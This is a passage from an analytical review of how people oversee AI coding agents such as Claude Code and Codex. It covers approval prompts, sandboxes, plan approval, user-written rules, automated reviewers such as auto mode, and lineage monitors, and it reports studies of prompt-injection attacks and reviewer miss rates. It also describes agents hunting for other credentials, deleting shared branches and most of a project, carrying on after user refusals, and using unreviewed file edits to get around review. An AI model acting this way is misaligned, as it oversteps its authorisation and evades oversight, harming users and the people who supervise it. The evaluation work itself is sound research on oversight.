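The approval rate rose as allow rules spread, with refusals falling from seven in 100 prompts to three. Allow rules should have the opposite effect, because they mostly remove prompts for familiar, harmless commands and leave the riskier ones. Agents may have got better at proposing sensible commands, or users may have become less careful. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either figure, so the two may not be comparable.

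### What a high approval rate means

Anthropic argues that an approval rate of 97% suggests many users are "clicking through reflexively". But it also acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Careful users would approve those too, so the high rate is weak evidence of reflexive clicking.

If one prompt in 500 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.8% of prompts. Claude Code's users refuse 3%, which is 15 times as many as danger alone would justify in this example.

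If 20 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous, two reviewers who each refuse 300 prompts both have an approval rate of 97%, however many of the dangerous ones they catch. An excellent reviewer might refuse all 20 dangerous prompts, plus 280 harmless ones because the agent was going about the task the wrong way. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of the dangerous prompts, like Anthropic's testers, would refuse about three of them and 297 harmless ones.

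If people refuse 3% of all prompts and a share p of prompts is dangerous, they catch at most 0.03/p of the dangerous ones. When p is one in 500, they could be catching every dangerous prompt. The approval rate is evidence of failure only if more than 3% of prompts are dangerous. If 10% were, people could be catching at most 30% of them. Anthropic doesn't estimate p, so we can't judge from the approval rate how well people review.

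The 39% rejection rate for plans is more informative, because it shows that users don't click yes to everything. But users often reject a plan just to get a better one, and there is more to disagree with in a plan. A user who has corrected the plan should also have less reason to refuse the steps that follow from it.

People may also care more about plans than about individual commands. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to attribute each meaningful decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only about 20% of those about how to do it. Someone who leaves the "how" to Claude may have no opinion about a particular command, and will approve it without being especially trusting or tired.

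Many dangerous choices are about how to do a task. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task. Without asking, it began searching the computer's settings and configuration files for other credentials it could use. The user's goal hadn't changed, and a plan for the task would probably not have mentioned credentials.

Approving a prompt without reading it can be reasonable. If reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds and one prompt in 500 is dangerous, a careful user spends about 83 minutes reading for each dangerous prompt they meet. That is worthwhile if the worst outcome is a leaked customer database, but not if it is an hour spent restoring a file. Users who work on both high-risk and low-risk projects should read much more carefully on the high-risk ones, and an average approval rate wouldn't show whether they do.

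Other evidence could separate justified trust from inattention:

- Refusals by type of action. People who read prompts should refuse deletions and uploads more often than test runs. People who don't will refuse them all at about the same rate.
- Time taken to answer. A fast yes to a long, unfamiliar script is hard to explain unless the user didn't read it.
- What the user does next. If people often undo an action soon after they approve it, the approval probably wasn't a considered decision.
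- Planted dangerous prompts, as in Anthropic's experiment.

The first three need only records of ordinary sessions. Anthropic's August figures compare commands with plans but don't break down the commands further.

### Do experienced users monitor instead?

Users who turn off approval prompts can still oversee an agent by watching it and stepping in when it goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that experienced users do roughly this. The paper covers people who signed up for Claude Code after September 19, 2025, and compares sessions by how much experience the user had.

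Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about ten sessions. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic believes that new users rarely need to interrupt the agent because they approve each action in advance, while experienced users let it work and intervene when needed. It concludes that experienced users "aren't necessarily abnegating oversight", and uses this interpretation to argue against rules requiring a person to approve every action.

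Anthropic names two other possible causes. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. At the time, Claude Code also required new users to approve actions by default, so part of the rise in auto-approval may come from users finding a setting they had wanted from the start.

A third possibility is that the most experienced users differed from the start. To reach 750 sessions between September 19 and the study's publication on February 18, a user had to start about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have disliked approval prompts from the first day.

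The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a simpler reason for scepticism, which is that even experienced users intervene in fewer than 10% of turns. But if most turns go well, even an attentive user will rarely interrupt, so a low intervention rate doesn't show inattention. The argument from the approval rate has the same flaw.

The number of actions in each turn is a bigger problem for Anthropic's reading. Anthropic's study of expertise found that a novice's message set off about five actions and an expert's about 12. If new and experienced users differ in the same way, new users would interrupt about once per 100 actions (5% of turns with five actions each) and experienced users about 0.75 times (9% of turns with 12). Interruptions per action would then fall with experience, even though interruptions per turn nearly double. This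 is only suggestive, because the study defines expertise as knowledge of the task, and a long-standing Claude Code user can be a novice at a particular task.

Auto-approval removes the prompts that users could refuse, so interruptions also have to replace those refusals. If each turn has four prompts and the user has an independent 3% chance of refusing each one, 11.5% of turns will include a refusal. Interruptions rise by only about four percentage points. In practice, refusals probably cluster in turns that are going badly, which would lower the 11.5%, but there is no obvious reason to think that users who switch to auto-approval intervene as often as before.

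The reasons for interrupting matter too. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions:

- 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction.
- 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.
- 7% came because the user had received enough help to carry on alone.
- 7% came because the user wanted to take the next step personally.
- 5% changed the requirements.

These common reasons suggest that people interrupt mostly to get a better result faster. Stopping a dangerous or unauthorised action isn't among them, although the list isn't exhaustive and some of the corrections may have stopped one. Interrupting to improve the result is a form of control, but it doesn't show that people would notice a harmful step in a task that appeared to be going well.

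Some evidence also suggests that people are least involved in tasks that require long chains of actions. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because the model used to produce them sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic also doesn't know what review its customers carry out later. Still, complex tasks give a series of small steps the most opportunity to add up to something harmful.

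Even a user who watches closely has little time to review each action. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and a message sets off about ten actions on average, so a typical action might last less than five seconds before the next one starts. An approval prompt makes the agent wait for the user, while an interruption may come after the agent has already deleted a file or sent an email.

This matters less when the user can undo the action, as they usually can. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of tool calls on its developer interface were irreversible. But a Claude Code session has about four turns, or roughly 40 actions, so if the same rate applied there, about one irreversible action would occur every three sessions. Monitoring could reasonably replace approval for most actions, but it is a bad substitute when the action is irreversible.

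### What developers say they do

Usage records can't reveal whether anyone was looking at the screen. Two studies asked developers directly.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers all used agents at least weekly for professional work, and each interview lasted about an hour, in July or August 2025. The interviewers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, and sorted the answers into four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it in real time, and reviewing the result.

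Participants rarely watched the agent in real time, and when they did look, they only glanced. Most never deliberately read its reasoning as it worked. Participants noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. An agent that misused its access quickly and confidently would not give such signs.

This counts against the idea that experienced users move from approving to monitoring, but not decisively. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Participants also gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this is why they didn't watch. And the interviews were done before the period Anthropic studied, in which people were starting to leave Claude Code running for longer.

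In the more recent study, more people said they intervene. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then used the interviews to design a survey. Another 115 people completed it, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works, and 52% said they check the result afterwards. But 40% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring. The options overlapped, and the same person may well do all three at different times.

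Records of real sessions give some evidence that users stay involved. *SWE-chat* (2026) sorted sessions with coding agents by how the user behaved, and the most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a steady goal and meticulously corrects what the agent produces. This type made up 36.7% even of "vibe coding" sessions, in which people largely leave the coding to the agent. These users clearly pay attention to the agent's output, but the code can be flawless even if the agent copied a password somewhere it shouldn't have while writing it.

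The evidence fits a weaker version of Anthropic's reading. Experienced users keep correcting the agent, but mostly after looking at what it has produced. Few seem to watch the individual actions that approval prompts used to show them.

### Habit and time pressure

About 48% of the survey respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after noticing that the agent kept asking for similar ones.

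Salerno and colleagues think the true share who have become less careful is probably higher, since people were reporting on themselves. Two other answers also suggest this. In a different part of the survey, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully.

Salerno and colleagues recruited participants through professional contacts, social media and online communities, so people with strong feelings about agents and permissions may have been more likely to take part. The survey's answer options came from the earlier interviews, so it is better for checking whether a pattern exists than for measuring how common it is.

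Time pressure had a similar effect to habit, and it doesn't take a long series of prompts. One interviewee said that if he had three hours to deliver something, he would read nothing, let the agent generate the code, test it, and ship it if it worked. Another approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish. A third complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent. If deadlines are a large part of the problem, reducing the number of prompts will help less than it would if fatigue alone were the cause, because someone in a hurry may not read even one.

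Respondents did say they save their attention for risky requests. About 77% said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. More than half said they would never give an agent administrator access. A 97% approval rate would be less worrying if users approved routine commands quickly and scrutinized the rest. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw, so people's stated intentions may not predict well what they do in the middle of a task.

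Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers also took shortcuts when reviewing an agent's work afterward. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the agent's output and explanations for anything odd, and trusted the agent when working with something unfamiliar. One had shipped a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier.

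Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these practices as necessary adaptations to having more work than anyone can check, which seems fair, but some are riskier than others. People who trust the agent in areas they don't know well check its work least where mistakes are hardest for them to recognise.

Relying on the plan may also help explain why people reject so many plans and so few commands, since they review the plan first and then assume the agent follows it. This often works for ordinary coding. It would fail in the invoice task, because the agent would encounter the hidden instructions only after the user had approved the plan.

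### Staying within permissions and exceeding the task

In interviews with Salerno and colleagues, several practitioners said they had seen agents do more than asked without crossing any boundary the software enforced. One had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others. Another gave an agent full permission, and it sometimes created extra files and edited the project's introductory document.

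The same thing happens with higher stakes. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. In another case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a shared system. That job could have belonged to someone else.

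A permission covers a place or a type of action, while the user has a particular task in mind. Someone who approves access to a workspace has decided that the agent may write there, but not which projects it should change. An approval prompt for each edit would give them another chance to object, but only if they noticed that the file belonged to the wrong project.

Refusing a request doesn't necessarily stop the agent from doing what the user refused, either. One interviewee was debugging with Codex in a mode where it should have asked for permission, and he refused several requests. The agent then stopped asking and carried on, and he couldn't tell whether it had found a legitimate alternative or was getting around his refusals. A user who refuses access to a password file might mean "don't read that file" or "don't do anything that needs the password", and a "No" button doesn't let them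 specify which. An agent that takes the narrow meaning can reach the forbidden outcome through several smaller steps that it has permission to take.

### Public reports of damaged files

In the interviews, users recalled what had gone wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* instead collected 290 public reports of problems, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports cover 13 agent products, with Claude Code the most common at 97. Of the 290, 205 are issues filed on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of software vulnerabilities.

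The researchers removed duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels. They could assign more than one cause to a report:

| Cause | Reports (of 290) |
|---|---|
| The software's safeguards | 218 |
| The model's behaviour | 168 |
| User review | 105 |
| – actions ran with automatic approval | 80 |
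| – prompts gave too little information | 31 |

Reports of prompts that had stopped appearing outnumber reports of uninformative prompts by more than two to one. This is consistent with Claude Code usage, where many users have switched most prompts off. According to the study, the two problems are connected because frequent prompts that reveal little give people a reason to stop reading them and allow everything. This is plausible and matches what practitioners say, but labels on separate reports can't show that one problem led to the other.

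One case shows how a safeguard can lead a user to turn it off. A user of Cursor, another coding agent, disabled its deletion protection so that the agent could delete duplicate files. It later deleted 90% of the project.

The reports also suggest that monitoring an agent and stepping in when something goes wrong is often not enough, even when the user notices quickly. The user noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the actual incidents and demonstrated attacks with a known outcome. Yet data was partly or wholly unrecoverable in 40% of the cases where the extent of recovery was known.

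The counts are useful as a list of ways things go wrong, but they can't show how often each one happens. A person who reads a prompt and refuses a dangerous command has nothing to report, so the collection contains hardly any cases where human approval worked. People are also more likely to write about a wiped drive than a lost paragraph. Inattentive approval may be undercounted, because someone complaining to a software maker has more reason to describe a fault in the product than to mention that they clicked "yes" without reading. The study also has no separate category for inattentive approval. Harm that nobody notices, such as a leaked password, appears mainly when a security researcher demonstrates it.

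Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed incidents. Another 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing that it harmed anyone.

Automatic approval figured in 28% of the 80 reports, and 25% of Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, according to Anthropic. The similarity of these figures doesn't show that working without prompts is hardly more dangerous than working with them, because the reports span two years and 13 products, many aren't about a session at all, and users of bypass mode may do different work. Comparing the risks would require knowing how many sessions of each kind took place and how many went wrong, including the ones nobody posted about.

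## Tests of ways to ask people less often

Bypass mode removes approval prompts and replaces them with almost nothing. Sandboxes, plan approval, user-written rules and automated reviewers also reduce the number of prompts, but each keeps some check on the agent. The evidence for them is uneven. Companies have published error rates for automated reviewers, but hardly anyone has tested whether plan approval stops dangerous actions.

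### Sandboxes

Anthropic reports in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that sandboxing cut approval prompts by 84% in its internal use. It doesn't say how many people or sessions the figure covers, and its engineers' work may suit a sandbox better than other people's work does.

The sandbox lets the agent's commands change files only in the working folder and reach the internet only through a separate program that checks each destination. Each limit depends on the other, because an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secret it can read, and one with unrestricted access to files could get out of the sandbox and regain network access.

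Both limits also apply to every program a command starts, so the operating system confines the script that `npm test` runs, whatever the script contains.

The person still chooses which folders and destinations the agent can use, and answers a prompt when it needs something outside them. The remaining prompts should be more worth reading. If one prompt in 500 was dangerous before, and every dangerous action crosses the boundary, then removing 84% of prompts raises the share to one in 80. Nobody seems to have measured whether people then catch more of the dangerous ones.

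A hijacked agent in a sandbox can still damage the files in its own folder, or send data to a destination the user has approved, as in the invoice task. Anthropic's claim that with sandboxing "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated" is therefore too strong. In a later post, Anthropic said that it had put most of its engineering effort in this area into containment, and that many of its most surprising security failures had also occurred there. Sandboxes also need upkeep, because each new capability has to be configured, and a user who gets tired of doing this can turn on bypass mode.

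### Approving a plan

Plan approval replaces many small questions with one larger one, which the person answers before the agent edits any source code. In Claude Code, the person can approve the plan, reject it, or rewrite it in a text editor.

According to Anthropic's documentation, accepting a plan also switches the session to a new permission mode. If the user started the session with bypass mode enabled, the option that usually leads to auto mode turns off further prompts instead. The user therefore decides with a single answer whether the plan is good and who will check the work. Microsoft recommends splitting this kind of bundled request. A smaller hazard is that Shift+Tab, which normally leaves plan mode, accepts the plan if pressed while the approval prompt is open.

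Users reject 39% of plans, so many of them evidently read the plans. But no published test seems to have measured how many people notice a dangerous step planted in one. Even users who caught every such step would need another safeguard against whatever the agent encounters after they approve the plan.

### Rules that people write in advance

Yan tested whether people could set an agent's limits once, in ordinary language, instead of deciding on each action. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant took 18 actions while handling email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

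One group approved or refused all 18 actions. For another group, a model had decided in advance to let eight actions run and send the other ten, including all seven that were overreach, to the person. The rule-writers first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Their prompts depended on those choices.

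| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Write rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The agent completed 94.1% of required actions when people approved everything, 96.9% when the model reviewed first, and a similar share when people wrote rules. The rule-writers saved an average of 13 seconds compared with people who approved everything, but the 95% interval ran from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost.

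The rule-writers blocked the least overreach. Their gap with the people who approved everything was still reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but their gap with the model's group was not. Yan added more rule-writers late in the study without random assignment, but this doesn't seem to have produced the result, because the gaps were slightly larger among participants recruited earlier.

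The rules protected people so little because most of them still left the decision to a prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. People who chose "never" didn't get a prompt, which could explain some of that high approval rate. But it can't explain why the agent carried out 60% of all overreach in this group, including actions that "never" rules blocked in the total, compared with 40% when people had to approve every action.

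The clearest case is private information, because every action in the study that involved it was overreach. A "never" rule would have blocked all of those actions without stopping any required work. Only ten of the 35 people who wrote rules chose "never", and 23 chose "ask". Of those 23, 15 then let the agent read their bank transactions and 17 let it read private messages.

Some of the overreach may have been welcome, since 30 of the 34 people asked to approve every action agreed to a call to the airport to confirm the flight. The pattern is the same without that call. People asked to approve every action accepted 32% of the remaining overreach prompts, the model's group 40%, and the rule-writers 61%.

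The middle column of the table deserves more attention than it gets in the study. The model flagged every overreach action, so people approved all the overreach that got through. Overreach made up 70% of their prompts, compared with 39% for people who saw all 18, but they refused no more of it than that group did. Fewer and better-chosen prompts didn't make people more careful here. However, the session included about two minutes of decisions, so it can't show what happens after 60 prompts, and nobody's real money was at stake.

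A working product would also make errors in deciding which tools spend money or delete things. In a separate test, Yan's classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. Yan suggests two features that the study did not test: proposing narrower rules after repeated decisions, such as always allowing messages to one recipient, and giving the user a short countdown to cancel a reversible action.

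### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the automated reviewer on March 24 as a research preview. It runs as follows:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. While auto mode is on, it sets aside allow rules broad enough to permit any code, such as a rule for every Python command, because those commands would otherwise never reach the reviewer.
2. Read-only actions and most file edits in the working folder go ahead without review. Anthropic's reason is that the user can inspect these edits later through version control, which records each change.
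3. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a fast filter. A model answers with a single yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the filter raises no objection, the action runs. If it does, the model gets the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and this second answer decides.
5. If the second check also blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and is expected to look for a safer way to continue. The person usually doesn't have to do anything.
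6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the person gets a prompt. Approving the action turns auto mode back on.

The last step is weaker than it looks, because a person who reaches this prompt has good reason to expect a false alarm. Anthropic's documentation says that repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems. Saying yes is also the quickest way to get back to uninterrupted work.

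The reviewer judges an action from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations from it because, according to Anthropic, an agent could give a persuasive excuse, such as claiming that the user had already approved something similar.

Anthropic also tested giving the reviewer other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's text and the tool results made the reviewer worse at recognising real overreach. When given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest cases, but it blocked actions the user had plainly requested because it could not see the requests.

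If the reviewer isn't given the results of tool calls and the agent proposes to cancel a particular job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. In the invoice task, the reviewer would have the "totals only" restriction and any earlier command that wrote `report.csv`, which is more history than an ordinary prompt shows, but not the vendor's note or the contents of the invoices. It might be able to recognise the raw rows, depending on how the agent had written the file.

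A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if something looks like an injected instruction. To succeed, an attack must get past the probe and then lead the agent to take an action that the reviewer approves without having read the attack.

### What auto mode misses

Anthropic measured the reviewer on three sets of actions, with and without the second check.

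| Test set | Actions | Error | Fast filter alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions | 52 | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In 10,000 ordinary actions, the second check reduces wrong blocks from about 850 to about 40, but it also lets through about five more of the 52 overreaching actions. If 20 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the reviewer would stop about 17 of them and about 40 harmless ones, so most of its blocks would still be mistakes. Users can tolerate this because the agent usually needs only one retry after a wrong block.

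The 17% is the most relevant figure because it comes from actions that agents actually attempted, but it is based on about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a model to detect.

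In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might tell the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, a set of proposed code changes. The agent then tries a force push, which can overwrite the shared history of the code. The reviewer identifies the force push as destructive but treats the user's seemingly related message as permission. It makes the same mistake when the user has approved a similar action earlier in the session. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

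The documentation from November 2026 describes a stricter standard. To clear a block, a user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch a force push would overwrite. The approval normally covers one action. Anthropic doesn't report a new miss rate for the 52 cases, so it isn't clear how well the reviewer follows this standard.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks where consent was deliberately unclear. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests for work on software systems. Each request makes the user's aim clear but leaves open which resources the agent may touch, how far the effects may spread or how much risk is acceptable. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode failed to stop 81.0% of those that exceeded what the user had authorized.

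Part of the problem was that file edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of the actions, skip review. Agents sometimes used these edits to get an effect that the reviewer would have examined if a command had produced it. For cleaning up leftover files, the miss rate was 92.9%.

The reviewer did little better on the 160 actions it did examine. It blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the safe ones, so on these tasks it was no more likely to block a dangerous action than a safe one.

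Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they chose unusually ambiguous tasks. They also tested the reviewer as it was in April 2026, before several rounds of changes. But the tasks isolate whether the reviewer can judge how much the user has agreed to, and it could not. Most of Anthropic's own misses came from the same problem.

Auto mode is difficult to test independently because Anthropic hasn't released its source, according to *Ajar* (2026). Outsiders can test it only inside Claude Code and only on actions that the agent proposes, so the study scored it on fewer cases than the other defences it compared.

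### Harm in real sessions and staged attacks

In August 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of manual approval and auto mode in real sessions from May and June. Its safety systems had already flagged these sessions for review, and all of them came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a score of at least 7 out of 10, about the level of deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

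These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of all sessions its systems flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, ten of which contained serious harm. If the systems flagged 159 manual and 417 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though both modes were equally safe. Auto mode might attract more flags, for instance because a blocked attempt looks alarming even though nothing happened.

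Users also chose their own modes, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, so manual sessions may have involved riskier systems. But auto-mode sessions tend to run longer, which gives each one more opportunities for harm and biases the comparison against auto mode.

The grading could also miss some harm. The reviewer's usual mistake is to read a user's words as permission for more than they covered. A grading model that made the same mistake would mark the resulting harm as something the user had asked for and leave it out of the count. This would lower auto mode's figure in particular, because auto mode lets those actions through. Anthropic doesn't report how often people agreed with the grades. The comparison is encouraging, but it can't establish that auto mode caused the lower figure.

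Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the reviewer by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked, and Anthropic then gave the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository was public. On a second set that Anthropic never had access to, the revised reviewer caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

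Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes the attacks Anthropic had studied, so it may be slightly too favourable. If the hidden set also started at 12%, the changes reported for it would bring its miss rate to just under 8%. The improvement carried over to unfamiliar attacks, which is a better sign than a perfect score on familiar ones would be. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so neither figure estimates how much the reviewer misses in ordinary use.

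### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's automated reviewer, Auto-review, leaves Codex's sandbox in place and decides only on requests to go beyond it.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, so those needed no reviewer. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to carry on after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times instead of three, more than 200 times as often.

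The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. OpenAI reasonably presents this as a measure of usability. It would be a poor measure of accuracy, because users may have approved requests without reading them.

Trębacz and colleagues tested safety mostly on synthetic cases. The reviewer refused 90.3% of overreaching actions. It also refused 99.3% of actions in which prompt injection led the agent to run outside code, leak secrets or upload data. That rate falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although the researchers often agreed with the reviewer that the missed cases weren't serious. On complete task records, the reviewer caught 96.1%, but a single refusal anywhere in a record counted as a catch.

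The 90.3% isn't directly comparable to the 83% that Anthropic's reviewer caught, because OpenAI generated its cases and Anthropic took its 52 from real sessions. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that it never examines what happens inside the sandbox.

Trajectory Labs compared the two products directly in July 2026, in a test that Anthropic commissioned. It ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each.

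| Attacks that succeeded | No reviewer | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |

No attack succeeded against auto mode, but almost none succeeded against the same Claude models in bypass mode, so the test shows little about what auto mode added. It is better evidence for Codex's reviewer, which prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The ranking of the two companies is less certain, because Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, left out the safeguards in each company's own browser tools, and tested a version of Auto-review that OpenAI has since replaced.

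### Where new users start

The two companies have chosen opposite defaults. Claude Code defaults to auto mode on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation from late November 2026. Anthropic also announced in October that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps for individual and team subscribers.

Some sessions still start in Manual mode, including those in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and those with models that auto mode doesn't support. Users who had saved a different default keep it. Scripts that run Claude Code without a person present also start in Manual mode. In those runs, Claude Code blocks any action that would need approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance.

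OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), a Chinese edition of its documentation from September 2026, recommends Codex's "Ask for approval" mode, in which a person approves requests, for most tasks. In the desktop app, users have to enable Auto-review in the settings before they can select it. Because most actions run in Codex's sandbox without a prompt, "Ask for approval" interrupts people much less often than Claude Code's Manual mode would.

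### The case for keeping a person

Wang and colleagues argue that agent security requires human participation because only the user knows what they meant. A request like "fix this bug" doesn't specify what the agent may touch, and a better model can't recover information that nobody supplied. They add that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate the model that judges it.

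AmPermBench supports the first point, since one would expect a reviewer to block safe and dangerous actions equally often if it lacked the fact that distinguishes them. Their argument from industry practice, that no deployed product relied on a model alone, is much weaker now that Anthropic has made auto mode the default.

The usual reply is that the human wasn't reviewing the actions anyway. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while its automated reviewer blocked 89%. Yan's participants approved nearly half of the overreaching actions that a model had flagged for them. Auto mode is very probably an improvement for people who click through prompts or would otherwise use bypass mode, but Anthropic says it is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

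Both arguments can be right, because a person answering an approval prompt has to notice danger and also say whether they want this particular action. Models now seem much better than distracted people at noticing an obvious danger, but they are poor at working out unstated wishes, which matter more in auto mode. A user who never typed "totals only" might still have objected to sending raw invoices to an auditor. The automated reviewer can enforce only limits that the user has expressed or that Anthropic has written into its rules.

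Different people make different mistakes, while a weakness in an automated reviewer is present in every session that uses it. The company can fix the weakness everywhere at once, as Anthropic did after Apollo's tests, but only after someone has found it.

Claude Code lets users combine the two approaches by adding ask rules to auto mode, so a person still decides on, say, every push to a shared repository. This reserves human attention for a few decisions that matter. The benefit may be limited, though, because in Yan's experiment most people chose the "ask" rule and then approved most of the overreach it sent them. A deny rule is safer for an action that should never happen, because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

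## Tests of monitors that follow the whole sequence of actions

A deny rule can block a named action, but it can't enforce a limit like "send only totals", which depends on how the agent made the file it is trying to send. Enforcing that limit requires a monitor that follows the whole task. Microsoft's testers found that most of the systems they attacked had no such monitor.

Hossain and colleagues built the lineage monitor behind their ledger and tested it separately from their interface study. The monitor traces each file to its sources and checks the effect of a consequential action against the user's limits.

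### Blocking what the monitor flags

The researchers tested the monitor on 24 pairs of tasks set aside during development. Each pair had a harmless version and one with an attack. The violation was cumulative in 16 pairs and local in eight. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, attempted each version five times, with at most 15 actions per attempt. The researchers replayed each run up to its first critical action and then continued it twice, once approving everything and once blocking whatever the monitor flagged or couldn't assess.

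| Out of 120 runs | Approve everything | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Llama: forbidden effects carried out | 52 | 6 |
| Llama: harmless tasks completed | 104 | 100 |
| Qwen: forbidden effects carried out | 58 | 7 |
| Qwen: harmless tasks completed | 110 | 106 |

Blocking prevented about 88% of the harm for each agent, but each agent completed four fewer tasks. The 88% overstates the gain over a real reviewer, because the comparison is with one who approves everything. If a person had approved 55% of the forbidden requests, as people given a short description did in the interface study, Llama would have carried out about 29 forbidden effects instead of 52, which is still far more than the six it carried out with blocking.

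In a separate detection test, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 scripted violations (89.2%), returned "unknown" for six and missed seven. It caught 95% of the local violations and 86.2% of the cumulative ones. It wrongly flagged five of 120 harmless actions and returned "unknown" for two others.

These results are promising, but the test was narrow. The 120 violations are five variants of each of 24 scripted attacks, so they are weaker evidence than 120 unrelated attacks. The researchers wrote both the attacks and the monitor. More capable agents might resist more of the injections, but they might also reach a forbidden outcome by routes the scripts don't include.

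### Which parts do the work

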